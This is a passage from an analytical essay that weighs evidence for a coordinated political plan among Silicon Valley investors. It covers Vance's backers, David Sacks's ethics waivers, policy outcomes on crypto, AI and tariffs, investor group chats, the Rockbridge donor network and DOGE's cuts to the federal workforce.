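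His memoir *Hillbilly Elegy* came out that year and made him famous. He moved back to Ohio in 2017 and joined Revolution, the firm of AOL co-founder Steve Case, who had endorsed Hillary Clinton. His colleagues there included Ron Klain, later Joe Biden's chief of staff, as Axios' *J.D. Vance's short career in venture capital* (2024) points out.

Vance then co-founded Narya Capital with Colin Greenspon, a former Mithril colleague. They raised $93 million from backers including Thiel, Andreessen, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the software entrepreneur Scott Dorsey, according to Axios' *J.D. Vance launches VC fund for startups beyond Silicon Valley* (2020). Dwoskin and Zakrzewski report that Thiel provided at least 15 per cent of the capital, which would be about $14 million.

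Narya's list of backers is weak evidence of a political project. Schmidt is a major Democratic donor, and Vance later called for the break-up of Google. Some of the firm's investments had political or religious associations, such as the video site Rumble, which is popular with conservatives, and the Catholic prayer app Hallow. One early investor was surprised by what looked like ideological bets, but Greenspon said the firm aimed for the best possible return.

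Vance had opposed Trump in 2016. Mathews reports that Thiel introduced him to Trump at Mar-a-Lago in 2021 and put $15 million behind his Senate campaign the following year. Vance was trailing in a crowded primary, and the money kept him in the race until Trump endorsed him in April 2022. He won the primary with 32 per cent of the vote. In the general election, a super PAC close to Mitch McConnell, the Senate Republican leader, spent about $30 million to help him. Thiel's contribution mattered most early on, when few other donors would have backed a first-time candidate.

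In 2024 Sacks, Helberg and Thiel repeatedly called Trump, urging him to choose Vance as his running mate, according to three people who spoke anonymously to Dwoskin and Zakrzewski. The Independent, citing a New York Times report, said Musk also pressed for Vance. On his podcast, Sacks said he was "probably one of a thousand people, or at least hundreds" who had offered Trump an opinion. Donald Trump Jr. and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson also wanted Vance, so the investors may not have determined the choice.

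The callers approached the same man in the same few weeks with a common aim, which looks like coordination at least. It is less clear that they agreed on what Vance should do in office. Sacks's argument for Vance was that he opposed foreign military interventions. Reuters reported that in March 2026, with the country at war with Iran, Sacks was publicly urging the administration to "declare victory and get out".

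Vance's positions have suited venture investors better than they have suited the largest technology companies. He wanted to break up Google, sympathised with Biden's competition regulator, Lina Khan, and opposed AI rules that he thought would protect established firms. A start-up investor could welcome all of these positions, but someone who had watched large companies buy out smaller ones in Ohio could also believe in them.

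### How unusual is this?

Other industries have placed many of their people in government. Three of the eight treasury secretaries who served between 1995 and early 2021 came from the investment bank Goldman Sachs: Robert Rubin under Bill Clinton, Henry Paulson under George W. Bush and Steven Mnuchin under Trump. Bush's chief of staff Joshua Bolten and Trump's first economic adviser Gary Cohn had also worked there. About a dozen lawyers from the law firm Jones Day joined the first Trump administration at its start, and Barack Obama took his attorney general and the head of the Justice Department's criminal division from another law firm, Covington & Burling.

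Given that record, a list of technology appointees is unremarkable. A president fills about 4,000 political posts, and anyone who searches them for links to a large industry will find some. A broader definition of a link makes them easier to find. Many wealthy Californians are connected to Thiel if shared investments, former employers and student newspapers all count.

A list of associates can still show where an industry has access. Goldman's alumni were concentrated at the Treasury, the department that matters most to banks, and the investors' associates were concentrated in AI policy and defence. But an official on such a list may not take that industry's side. Gary Gensler, a former Goldman partner, became one of the banks' toughest opponents after Obama put him in charge of regulating derivatives, the contracts through which banks trade risk.

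An appointment is good evidence of a plan only if the official does something that his own career, the president's wishes and his party's usual policy do not already explain. Evidence that an investor had asked for that action would strengthen the case. Kupor's post at the Office of Personnel Management is especially relevant because the agency oversees the civil service that Yarvin wanted to dismiss. But Kupor arrived in July 2025, after DOGE had begun its cuts.

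Goldman executives usually left the bank and sold their shares when they entered government. Paulson, for example, sold about $500 million of Goldman stock in 2006. Sacks, by contrast, stayed on as a partner at Craft Ventures.

### Conflicts of interest and Sacks's waivers

The main federal conflict-of-interest rule is section 208 of the criminal code, *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (U.S. Code, 2009). It makes it a crime for an executive-branch employee to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular government matter in which he has a financial interest. The interests of his spouse, minor children and business partners count as his own. The rule covers special government employees but not the president or vice president.

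A financial interest here means a real possibility of gain or loss from the matter. The government's ethics guide, *18 U.S.C. § 208*, explains that someone could own a large share of a company and have only a small interest in a decision that barely affects its value. The statute sets no minimum amount, but regulations exempt some trivial or remote interests.

An official with a conflict of interest can stay out of the matter (recusal), sell the asset, or ask the person who appointed him for a waiver. To grant one, that person must decide before the work begins that the interest is "not so substantial" as to be likely to affect the integrity of the official's service. Waivers predate this administration. Paulson promised in 2006 to stay out of Goldman's affairs, but received a waiver at the height of the 2008 financial crisis so that he could deal with the bank.

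Sacks sold assets and obtained waivers. He and Craft sold more than $200 million in cryptocurrency holdings, of which at least $85 million was his. They had owned Bitcoin, Ethereum and Solana, according to *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* (Weiss, 2025). In March 2025 the White House gave him a waiver for his remaining holdings. It covered policy for the whole digital-asset industry, according to The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*. A second memorandum in June covered AI and documented his sale of stakes in companies such as Meta and Musk's xAI (Axios, 2025).

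The White House justified Sacks's first waiver by noting that his remaining stakes in private crypto companies were less than 3.8 per cent of his investments. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025) that outsiders could not check this, because Sacks's financial disclosure was confidential. Judging stakes by percentage also lets richer officials keep larger holdings. If Sacks had $1 billion invested, for example, 3.8 per cent would be $38 million.

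The dispute grew in late 2025, when the New York Times reported that Sacks still had 449 stakes in companies with ties to AI and had positioned himself to benefit from his role. Public Citizen's *David Sacks’ Financial Conflicts Mean He Can No Longer Credibly Serve* called on him to resign. In Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, said he had been given "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a presidential pardon granted in advance. The count of 449 is less significant than it sounds, because by 2025 a great many software companies could claim some tie to AI.

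Sacks denies that he profited. He said he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of promising investments at a substantial cost to himself, and that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers. The cost is easy to believe, because special government employees, unlike full-time officials, cannot postpone capital gains tax when they sell assets to avoid a conflict. Fortune (2025) listed OpenAI's Sam Altman and Salesforce's Marc Benioff among the executives who defended him.

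Sacks's argument that relies on the ethics office is weaker. Warren pointed out that the White House had to consult the office but could decide on the waivers itself. Trump had fired the office's director a month before the first waiver, and by May its acting head was Jamieson Greer, who was also Trump's trade representative. On the day Warren wrote, Sacks was also reportedly co-hosting a $1.5 million-a-head dinner for a super PAC allied with Trump.

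Senator Warren and seven colleagues later questioned whether he had exceeded his limit of 130 days, or two and a half days a week over a year, in a letter published by her office (2025). Craft said that he split his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay within the limit.

His new post on the president's science council has a looser standard. The appointing official can grant a waiver to special government employees on advisory committees by certifying that the need for their services outweighs the potential conflict. The usual argument for this is that such committees only give advice.

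All of this matters for honest government, but it is weak evidence of a plan. If Sacks did stand to profit from the policies he promoted, self-interest would be enough to explain why he promoted them, without any shared plan.

### A scorecard of policy

The investors and their companies made public demands on at least six subjects. None of the demands would change elections or the constitution, so whether they were met is better evidence of the investors' influence than of an attempt to carry out Yarvin's programme.

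| Subject | What many of the investors wanted | Result | Who else wanted this result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency | Clear legal status and fewer lawsuits | Mostly won | Trump, the exchanges, some Democrats |
| Federal AI policy | Light rules and faster building | Mostly won | OpenAI, Google, chipmaker Nvidia |
| Defence technology | More work for newer firms | Won | Army leaders, both parties in Congress |
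| Tariffs | Low tariffs | Mostly lost | Trump, steelmakers, some trade unions |
| Skilled-worker visas | Easier hiring from abroad | Lost | Steve Bannon, opponents of immigration |
| State AI laws | One national rule in their place | Not won | State officials, AI safety groups, Bannon |

**Cryptocurrency.** Sacks chaired a presidential working group on digital assets, which published 166 pages of recommendations in July 2025. The group criticized "regulatory overreach" under Biden, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Trump signed the GENIUS Act that month, the first federal law on stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. The Justice Department had already disbanded its national cryptocurrency enforcement team, according to a memorandum by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb.

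The industry did not need a hidden plan to get this. Trump's family owns a cryptocurrency business, and 18 Senate Democrats voted for the act. In the *Industry Letter to White House on End of Year Priorities*, crypto groups asked federal agencies for further steps and noted that these matched the working group's recommendations.

The act also fits poorly with *The Sovereign Individual*'s prediction that digital money would free the rich from governments. Stablecoin issuers must submit to official supervision and back each token with dollars or safe assets such as short-term US government debt. As people hold more stablecoins, issuers need to buy more of that debt.

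A broader law on which agency should regulate which tokens proved harder to pass. The House passed a bill in July 2025, but a Senate committee postponed its vote in January 2026 after Coinbase withdrew its support. Andreessen Horowitz, Coinbase's partner in funding Fairshake, wanted to go ahead.

Three days after taking office, Trump ordered his advisers to write an AI Action Plan. The order, reproduced by CustomsMobile, made the holder of Sacks's post one of the officials responsible, and Krishnan helped shape the plan. The plan favoured fast construction and few restrictions. But according to the law firm Skadden's summary (2025), it added the condition that advanced models bought by the government should reflect "objective truth" and not what the administration considers ideological bias.

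Sacks also urged senators to drop new limits on exporting advanced chips, according to Mintz's *White House Pushes Back on Microchip Export Restrictions* (2025). Congress left the limits out of that year's defence bill. Nvidia, which makes the chips, had lobbied hard against the limits, while Anthropic supported tighter export controls. In September 2026 Trump was still promising not to let AI development slow down, according to CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force"*. But he had also been considering whether the government should take stakes in AI companies, according to Reuters' *Trump AI policy adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave position* (2026). State ownership would depart sharply from the free market that Andreessen argued for in his manifesto.

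Palantir's ten-year, $10 billion agreement with the Army does not commit the Army to spending that much. A single contract should reduce fees and delays but could also make Palantir harder to replace.

Palantir was expanding its government work well before 2025. In 2016 it sued the Army, arguing that the Army planned to develop its own battlefield intelligence software without properly considering products already on sale, as a 1994 law required. Palantir won the case, and the Army awarded it the work in 2019. Immigration officials had been using its software since Obama's presidency, and the Biden administration awarded it a $480 million contract for Maven, a system that helps commanders identify targets. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised that contract's ceiling to about $1.3 billion.

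Palantir's accounts give a rough check on how much political friends may have helped it. Its revenue from the US government grew by about 30 per cent in 2024 and 55 per cent in 2025, while its revenue from American businesses grew faster, by 54 per cent and then 109 per cent. Political favour cannot easily explain the growth in private sales, so demand for AI software probably accounts for much of the growth in both, though favour may still have helped a little. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) reports that Vance once had a small investment in Anduril, another new defence contractor, and that Craft Ventures has one too.

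On the three subjects above, the investors were asking for things that Trump or the Army already favoured. Trade was a stronger test of their influence because Trump had believed in tariffs for decades. In April 2025 he announced tariffs on almost every country. Musk said he hoped for no tariffs between the United States and Europe. The market turmoil that followed led several technology companies to postpone their stock market listings, which venture funds rely on to get their money back.

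Trump soon exempted smartphones, computers and chips from the tariffs, a valuable concession to companies such as Apple. But most of the tariffs stayed in place until the Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the emergency law behind them did not authorise them. Small importers and a group of states had brought the cases. Trump immediately imposed new tariffs under another law.

**Skilled-worker visas.** Krishnan's appointment in December 2024 set off a public row among Trump's supporters because he favoured skilled immigration, as Brady (2026) recalled in *Senior AI Advisor to Leave Trump Administration*. Musk defended the H-1B visa, which lets companies hire up to 85,000 new skilled foreign workers a year, and Trump sided with him. Nine months later, Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B applications for workers abroad. Google can afford the fee, but for a start-up that has raised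 $4 million, hiring one engineer this way would take 2.5 per cent of its capital before salary.

**State AI laws.** Sacks, OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz wanted the federal government to override state rules on AI. The House voted for a ten-year ban on such rules in May 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. After another attempt in Congress failed, Trump signed an order in December directing the Justice Department to challenge state laws it considered too burdensome.

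The opposition included Republicans as well as Democrats and AI safety groups. Michigan Public reported that Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, went to Mar-a-Lago to lobby against Sacks. Bannon complained that opening a nail salon in Washington involved ten times more regulation than AI did.

Trump's order could lead to lawsuits, but only Congress or the courts can set a state law aside. California's law requiring large AI developers to publish safety plans has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as The Paypers, a financial news site, reported in November. Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026, seven months after Trump signed the order.

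## How closely do they coordinate, and where do they disagree?

Most of what outsiders know about the investors' private conversations comes from the journalist Ben Smith, who interviewed about 20 members of their group chats. His 2025 Semafor article, *The group chats that changed America*, described a network of WhatsApp and Signal groups centred on Marc Andreessen. Smith called the chats the most important place where technology investors and the American right formed their alliance.

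### The group chats

Sriram Krishnan, later Trump's adviser on AI, started a WhatsApp group called Build in spring 2020, soon after Andreessen published *It's Time to Build*. It had about a dozen members, all prominent in Silicon Valley. Within a year Krishnan had set up dozens more groups on subjects such as engineering, design and artificial intelligence. Erik Torenberg, an entrepreneur whom Andreessen's firm hired in 2025, separately created groups for technology founders, and more political ones on Signal. Members could set messages to disappear after as little as 30 seconds.

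Two participants told Smith that Trump rarely came up when these early chats turned to politics. Executives complained about employees who wanted them to make public statements on race or transgender rights. They also discussed how to defeat Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's progressive district attorney, whom voters removed in June 2022. Defeating this one local official is the clearest common goal in Smith's account.

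Andreessen wrote constantly in group chats. One correspondent had the impression that he spent "half his life on 100 of these at the same time". In 2020 he joined a Signal group called Everything Is Fine, whose members included several signatories of an open letter in Harper's Magazine defending free debate. A year later two members co-wrote a New York Times article against state laws that restricted teaching about race. The group's conservatives, who had considered the two allies, felt betrayed. According to one participant, Andreessen attacked one of them, the writer Thomas Chatterton Williams, "in a quite personal way", and the group broke up.

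Chris Rufo, a conservative activist who also belonged to that group, told Smith that he saw the chats as "a good investment of my time to radicalize tech elites". He considered them the most promising new partners for the right. If Rufo is right about his own role, the investors were partly the targets of a political campaign, which makes it less likely that they had a finished programme and recruited writers to promote it.

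Richard Hanania, a conservative academic, recalled that Andreessen asked him in May 2022 to set up a group chat of "smart right-wing people". He gathered eight or ten, and later added the broadcaster Tucker Carlson. Hanania left in June 2023 after arguing with the others about Trump's false claims of a stolen election. He thought the group had come to discourage criticism because "what really matters is defeating the left". A friend of Andreessen's said it was Hanania whose politics had shifted.

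Torenberg started the 300-member Signal group Chatham House, named after the British think tank, in summer 2024. Its members included the economist Larry Summers, the Democratic analyst David Shor and the billionaire Mark Cuban, who supported Kamala Harris and argued with the conservatives. Torenberg said he wanted left and right to talk to each other, but two conservative members said they used the group to move wavering centrists towards the Republicans.

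The group began to split in April 2025, after Trump announced his tariffs. David Sacks complained that it had "become worthless since the loudest voices have TDS [Trump derangement syndrome]" and asked Torenberg to start another one with "just smart people". Carlson, the cryptocurrency investor Tyler Winklevoss and Shaun Maguire of the venture firm Sequoia soon left. That month, Joe Lonsdale also accused Balaji Srinivasan of "insane CCP [Chinese Communist Party] thinking". Srinivasan answered that China had "executed extremely well over 45 years". After Smith asked about the exchange, both men quickly said on X that it was a normal disagreement between friends.

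### What the chats can prove

Most of the messages no longer exist. One member showed Smith a few recent texts from the Chatham House chat, but in Hanania's group only the chat's old names survived, among them "Biden 2024 Reelect Committee". For the rest, Smith relied on participants' memories. Many participants were fond of the groups and a few had left in anger, and both could easily exaggerate how much the chats mattered.

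A few screenshots have since surfaced. In July 2025 the Washington Post reported that Andreessen had messaged a group of AI researchers and Trump administration officials, writing that universities would "pay the price" for their diversity policies. The messages show a private citizen giving officials his strong opinion directly, but they do not show him assigning anyone a task.

The political journalist Mark Halperin came closest to describing a division of labour when he said that Trump supporters across the country used overlapping chats to share "links, intel, tactics, strategy, and ad hoc assignments". But he gave no example of an assignment, and he was talking about a much wider group than the investors.

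A plan would also be hard to keep secret in a large chat. Messages from the Chatham House chat reached a reporter within a year of its founding. Even at Grimes's highest leak rate, a group of 300 would have only about a 7 per cent chance of exposure in that time. People are probably more careless with gossip than with the crimes and state secrets Grimes studied. So if members had discussed a detailed programme there, someone would probably have mentioned it by now. This argument is weak for a chat of eight people who trust one another.

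Williams, the writer Andreessen attacked, said an outsider would think the people in these circles were "arriving at conclusions independently" when they were talking to one another all day. Those conversations were coordination, but it is harder to say how far they changed anyone's mind, since people who already leaned right were more likely to join a right-wing chat and stay in it.

The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 shows that such coordination needs little common purpose. Semafor reports that worries about the bank spread through WhatsApp groups and turned into a run. Customers trying to save their own deposits tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day, which brought down a bank that many of their companies depended on.

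Smith compared the chats to JournoList, an email group with hundreds of members that the liberal writer Ezra Klein founded in the 2000s. Smith was a member but mostly just read the messages. The group closed in 2010 after a leak to the conservative Daily Caller damaged some members' careers. Conservatives had accused its members of deciding in private what liberals would say in public, and Smith has come to think they were partly right. He argues that such groups can encourage conformity and turn public debate into a contest between prepared teams. He says anti-Trump liberals now coordinate on Signal too.

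One difference is that the newer chats included very rich men. A participant said that writers, even those proud of their independence, "were bending toward the billionaires". Klein could offer journalists companionship and advice, but Andreessen could also invest in their companies.

### Donor clubs

The organised donor groups have left better records than the chats. The one closest to the tech right is the Rockbridge Network, which JD Vance founded in 2019 with Chris Buskirk, an Arizona insurance entrepreneur and conservative media figure. Particle.news' *Report Details Secret Donor Network Working to Extend MAGA and Elevate J.D*, a summary of a Washington Post investigation, traces the network to a meeting that Vance and Peter Thiel called in Rockbridge, Ohio. The guests included Carlson and the Republican donor Rebekah Mercer.

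Reuters' *Tech donor network co-founded by JD Vance seeks to push America to* (2024) drew on three confidential documents and about half a dozen people who knew the group, Rockbridge. According to its prospectus, members pay between $100,000 and $1 million. A source put the membership at 150 to 200 and the 2024 budget at $70 million to $80 million. If dues covered the whole budget, the average member would have paid roughly $430,000. Musk gave nearly four times Rockbridge's budget in the same election cycle.

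The prospectus divides the work among five political groups and a super PAC. They pay for opinion polls and right-wing investigative journalism, turn out voters in contested states, and encourage churchgoers to become politically active. Two of the groups and another super PAC, which Buskirk led, planned to put about 5,000 people in the field to help Trump and Vance. At the network's retreat in April 2024, Trump spoke by video and his campaign co-chair, Susie Wiles, gave a presentation on winning the White House.

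Rockbridge does not have to name its donors. Two sources told Reuters that Thiel is one of them, and that Blake Masters and the investor Omeed Malik are members. Thiel's spokesperson did not reply, and Vance's declined to comment. Vance appeared to have no formal role in Rockbridge by then, although two of its officials also worked on his fundraising team.

The prospectus is good evidence of a joint plan, because it names a common aim and assigns tasks, and the people who paid for those tasks read it. But the aim is to elect Republicans and build organisations that can keep Trump's movement going, which is what political parties and their donors normally do. As far as the reporting shows, the prospectus does not call for company rule or an end to elections.

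The network may also be less effective than its budget suggests. Some longtime attendees privately doubt that it has come close to delivering on its goals, according to a New York Times report excerpted in *Rockbridge Network*, an entry in LittleSis, a database of powerful people's connections. Membership also buys access to politicians, which may be the main reason some members pay. Malik and Buskirk also helped found Executive Branch, a private club in Washington, with Donald Trump Jr. in 2025. It reportedly charges up to $500,000 to join, and Sacks was an early member.

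A Brazilian investigation could change assessments of Rockbridge. Fish 4 News' *Brazil investigates possible election interference linked to JD Vance-founded network* (2026) reports that on 27 October a Supreme Court judge, Flávio Dino, ordered police to examine possible foreign support for presidential candidates, including alleged links between Rockbridge and Flávio Bolsonaro's campaign. Bolsonaro had lost to President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva two days earlier. The order does not accuse Vance or Thiel personally. *PF investiga possível apoio de rede ligada a JD Vance a Flávio* (Campos, 2026) reports that Rockbridge and Bolsonaro both deny wrongdoing.

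Pedroso de Campos (2026), in *Registro de empresa ‘Rockbridge Brazil’ nos EUA tem nome de assessor de*, found that a Chris Applegate had registered a company called Rockbridge Brazil in Wyoming. An adviser to Vance has the same name, and the White House did not respond to questions about it. Hashim found the name again among the directors of Innovation Council Action, the campaign group with links to Sacks's firm. If all three are the same man, he connects Vance's donors to both projects. Secret and illegal foreign funding would count as a conspiracy, though one to sway a Brazilian election, and the police have not yet established that any took place.

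Technology donors on the Democratic side organise too. *Tech Billionaire John Doerr Funnels Millions to Democrats Through New 'Dark Money'* (Moore, 2026) reports that Doerr, who chairs the venture firm Kleiner Perkins, set up a nonprofit that gave more than $10 million in 2025 to Democratic groups that do not reveal their donors. The American Prospect, a left-wing magazine, obtained a fundraising pitch from the "abundance" movement, which wants government to make it easier to build homes and infrastructure. The magazine's article, *New Documents Detail Nine-Figure, Silicon Valley–Funded Abundance Movement* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026), says Silicon Valley elites orchestrate the movement. The magazine opposes them, so "orchestrate" may be too strong, but a written pitch to donors is the same kind of evidence as Rockbridge's prospectus.

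### What technology founders believed in 2017

People who agree may not need to coordinate. The best survey of technology founders' opinions is nearly ten years old. For *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2019) drew a random sample of founders and chief executives from Crunchbase, a database of technology companies. They contacted 4,245 people in February 2017, and 691 (16 per cent) replied. About 600 remained after the researchers removed those who were neither US citizens nor residents. Most were millionaires, and the typical respondent's company had raised well over $1 million.

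The researchers also asked 1,152 political donors and 1,636 members of the public the same questions. Three-quarters of the founders had supported Hillary Clinton in 2016, and 8.8 per cent, or roughly 50 people, had supported Trump. The founders were about as liberal as Democratic donors on taxes and welfare. For example, 83 per cent favoured higher taxes on incomes above $1 million, and 82 per cent supported universal healthcare even if it meant raising taxes.

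The founders' views on regulation resembled those of Republicans. About 82 per cent wanted the government to make it easier to fire workers, and 74 per cent thought labour unions had too much influence, compared with 18 per cent of Democratic donors. No other group in the study combined these views. Few of the founders were libertarians. Only 23.5 per cent said they would like a government limited to defence and policing, compared with 68.4 per cent of Republican donors.

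Founders gain from light regulation, so the researchers tried to separate the founders' values from their interests. *The Rise of the 'Liberaltarian'* (Gelfand, 2020) includes an interview with two of the researchers about one of their experiments. The researchers asked some people whether Uber should be able to charge more when demand is high, and others whether florists should be able to charge more on holidays such as Valentine's Day. The public divided about evenly on both questions. Almost all the founders approved of both practices, although they had no stake in the price of flowers. Computer science students at Stanford held similar views before they had founded anything.

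So a shared outlook, as well as parallel interests, explains much of what these people agree on, and it seems to form before the group chats could have had much effect. But the survey's policy questions did not cover elections or the courts, so it does not show how many founders would give up democracy for something else. The ordinary millionaires it surveyed may also think differently from the few billionaires who dominate political spending.

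### What has changed since

Newer evidence comes mainly from donations and endorsements, which don't show what people believe about taxes or healthcare. By those measures, the move to the right involved a lot of money but fairly few people. Most of the new money came from Musk, while Reid Hoffman and Dustin Moskovitz kept giving heavily to Democrats.

More than 100 venture capitalists signed a pledge to support Kamala Harris when it opened in July 2024, and several hundred more signed later. Hoffman, Cuban and Vinod Khosla, an early backer of OpenAI, were among the first to sign. Employees of Google's parent company, Amazon and Microsoft also gave far more to Harris than to Trump. These counts leave out the many who kept quiet, so they do not measure how far the typical founder has moved since 2017.

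Broockman and Neil Malhotra expected in 2020 that technology donors would stay with the Democrats and pull the party to the right on regulation and labour. In California that has largely happened. New super PACs with technology money spent tens of millions of dollars in 2026 to help some Democrats against more progressive opponents, and almost all the candidates they backed won, according to CalMatters' *After Silicon Valley spending spree, more moderate Democrats are heading to the* (2026). In the governor's race, some Silicon Valley donors first backed Matt Mahan, the mayor of San Jose. After he lost the primary, several of them turned to another Democrat, Xavier Becerra, as Pho reported in *After tough primary loss, some Silicon Valley donors regroup to back Becerra* (2026).

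The forecast missed the investors who changed parties, but their move is consistent with the survey. Someone who agrees with Democrats on taxes and with Republicans on regulation has to decide which matters more. Under Biden, regulators sued cryptocurrency exchanges and tried to block mergers that investors were counting on. Many of the donors who switched could have done so at about the same time without anyone organising it.

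### The quarrels

The biggest quarrel was between Musk and Trump. In June 2025, days after leaving DOGE, Musk called the president's main tax and spending bill a "disgusting abomination". Trump threatened to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies, and Tesla's shares fell 14 per cent in one day. In July Musk announced a new party, the America Party. Sacks, a close friend of Musk, stayed in the White House.

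Trump and Musk made up gradually, and their need for each other is enough to explain why. They shook hands in September at the memorial service for the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, and in November Musk attended a White House dinner. That month Trump again nominated Musk's associate Jared Isaacman to run NASA, after withdrawing his first nomination just before the quarrel. Musk gave up on the new party and put his money into Republican campaigns.

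The investors disagreed about trade and immigration with the politicians they had helped to elect. In 2017, 87 per cent of founders thought free trade agreements were a good thing and 56 per cent wanted more immigration. Musk called Peter Navarro, the White House adviser most closely associated with tariffs, a "moron", and Srinivasan became a leading critic of the tariffs. Rufo told Semafor that there was "a big split on the tech right". Steve Bannon, who wants much less immigration, called Musk "truly evil" after their dispute over skilled-worker visas.

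The investors' business interests conflict on China. Tesla makes about half its cars in Shanghai, so Musk has a strong reason to want good relations with China. Palantir and Anduril sell to the US military, which is preparing for a possible war with China. Lonsdale co-founded Palantir, while Srinivasan lives in Singapore and expects American power to decline. Their argument in the Chatham House group chat is a more reliable sign of real disagreement than a public feud, because neither man expected an audience beyond the chat.

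Partners in the same firm also disagree over candidates. Horowitz endorsed Trump with Andreessen in July 2024, but told employees in October that he and his wife would make a significant donation to support Harris, a friend of theirs. Khosla supported Harris, while Keith Rabois, a partner at his firm, supported Trump. Hoffman, Thiel's former colleague at PayPal, helped pay for the writer E. Jean Carroll's lawsuit against Trump.

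### Can allies quarrel and still share an aim?

Critics can reasonably reply that quarrels are weak evidence against a shared plan, since people often work together despite disliking one another. The Whigs and Tories who invited William of Orange to England in 1688 agreed on stopping James II, then argued over who should have the crown. Lonsdale made a similar point about Srinivasan when he wrote on X that the two would "always be on the same side against communists and lefty journalists".

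This reply does weaken the evidence. The earlier illustration assumed that public feuds were a third as likely with a plan as without one, which lowered the probability of a plan from about 14 per cent to 5. If feuds are common even among people with a plan, and the right figure is two-thirds, the probability falls only to 10 per cent. The feuds would not count as evidence only if they were equally likely with or without a plan.

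The subject of a disagreement also matters. Partners in a plan to weaken the federal government could disagree about China policy for years without much harm to the plan, but they could hardly back opposing presidential candidates, because the plan would depend on a particular candidate winning. Hoffman and Moskovitz therefore cannot belong to any plan that depends on Trump, although many maps of the investors' connections would place them one link away from Thiel. Musk's break with Trump is harder to classify. He objected to a bill because it would increase the national debt. Someone who wanted a smaller state might well make that objection, but Musk risked his access to the government by making it.

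None of these people seems to have been punished much within the group for breaking ranks, and a cartel that lenient with defectors would not last long. Hanania lost his place in a chat, as the liberals had before him. Trump threatened Musk's contracts, but Trump is not one of the investors, and Musk's artificial intelligence company raised $10 billion in debt and equity less than a month after the quarrel.

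Rockbridge's members pay into a common fund, and its staff divide the work. The members also have a candidate in Vance, whom some of them have supported since before he held office. A joint plan is therefore likely among perhaps 200 people. Judging by the published names, a minority of them made their money in technology. Andreessen's chats reached more of the industry, but what survives from them is mostly argument.

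## Was the Department of Government Efficiency the plan in action?

The technology investors had their best opportunity to carry out any plan they had for the American state in the first months of 2025. Elon Musk led DOGE with the president's public support, and his staff gained access to the government's payment and personnel systems. DOGE plainly involved a joint plan in Bratman's sense, but Trump had announced its aim before he took office. The dispute is about whether DOGE also served a purpose that Yarvin or the investors had worked out beforehand.

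### From a newspaper article to an executive order

Musk proposed a cost-cutting commission during the 2024 campaign and promised to save $2 trillion. He also said that a 15 per cent reduction would not affect any critical services, according to the Washington Examiner's *What DOGE’s failure says about Trump’s second term*. The two figures were inconsistent, since $2 trillion was about 30 per cent of that year's federal spending.

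In November 2024 Musk and the entrepreneur Vivek Ramaswamy set out their plan in a Wall Street Journal article. According to *I was wrong about DOGE* (Saul, 2026), they would serve as outside volunteers, audit the government's finances, and then modernise it and reduce its workforce. They also argued that a president could dismiss large numbers of federal workers, and that the Supreme Court would probably let him refuse to spend some of the money Congress had approved. Because Musk signed the article two months before he started work, it is better evidence of his intentions than anything Yarvin wrote. He and Ramaswamy called for a smaller government with fewer rules, and did not propose ending elections.

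Isaac Saul, founder of the news site Tangle and an early supporter of DOGE, writes that things went wrong almost immediately. By January 2025 Musk had halved his target to $1 trillion. Ramaswamy left, and the outside volunteers became part of the government.

On his first day in office, Trump signed the order founding DOGE, published in the Federal Register as *Establishing and Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency"* (2025). The order renamed the US Digital Service, a White House technology unit, as the US DOGE Service, and created a temporary organisation inside it that would end on 4 July 2026. Each agency head had thirty days to form a DOGE team of at least four people, typically a leader, an engineer, a personnel specialist and a lawyer. Formally, these teams only advised the agency heads. Agencies also had to give DOGE "full and prompt access" to all unclassified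 records and computer systems, as far as the law allowed.

This first order described DOGE's work as modernising software. By the end of February, Trump had signed others that went much further. The White House's *Implementing The President’s “Department of Government Efficiency” Workforce Optimization Initiative* (2025) announced "a critical transformation of the Federal bureaucracy", and required agencies to prepare for large-scale layoffs and hire no more than one person for every four who left. Further orders directed agencies to review their regulations, contracts, grants and leases with their DOGE teams.

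Musk's authority was never clear. On 17 February a White House official told a court that Musk was an adviser to the president who did not work for DOGE and could not make government decisions himself. Two days later, Trump said publicly that he had put Musk in charge.

### Inside the agencies

Musk's staff went first to the offices that serve the rest of the government, where a small group could affect every department. These included the Office of Personnel Management, the General Services Administration (which handles buildings and many contracts), and the part of the Treasury that makes payments.

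On 28 January the personnel office emailed about two million civil servants, offering to pay them until the end of September if they resigned. The email's subject line was "Fork in the Road", which Musk had used for an ultimatum to Twitter's staff in 2022. About 75,000 people accepted the first offer, and later rounds brought the total to roughly 154,000, or one in fifteen civil servants. Yarvin had once guessed that nine in ten would leave on full pay. Agencies also dismissed about 25,000 probationary employees, mostly people in their first year or two in a job, who have less legal protection.

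The best figures for the whole year come from *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026), a report on 22 large agencies by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Nearly 378,000 employees left these agencies during 2025 and about 127,000 joined. By January 2026 the agencies' combined workforce had shrunk by more than 11 per cent. About 65 per cent of the departures came in the second half of the year, after Musk had gone, as people who had accepted the resignation offer left. DOGE did not cause all the departures, because the total includes retirements and resignations that would have happened in any year.

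The cuts were uneven. The Department of Education lost over 45 per cent of its staff, while the Department of Homeland Security, which enforces immigration law, lost about 1 per cent.

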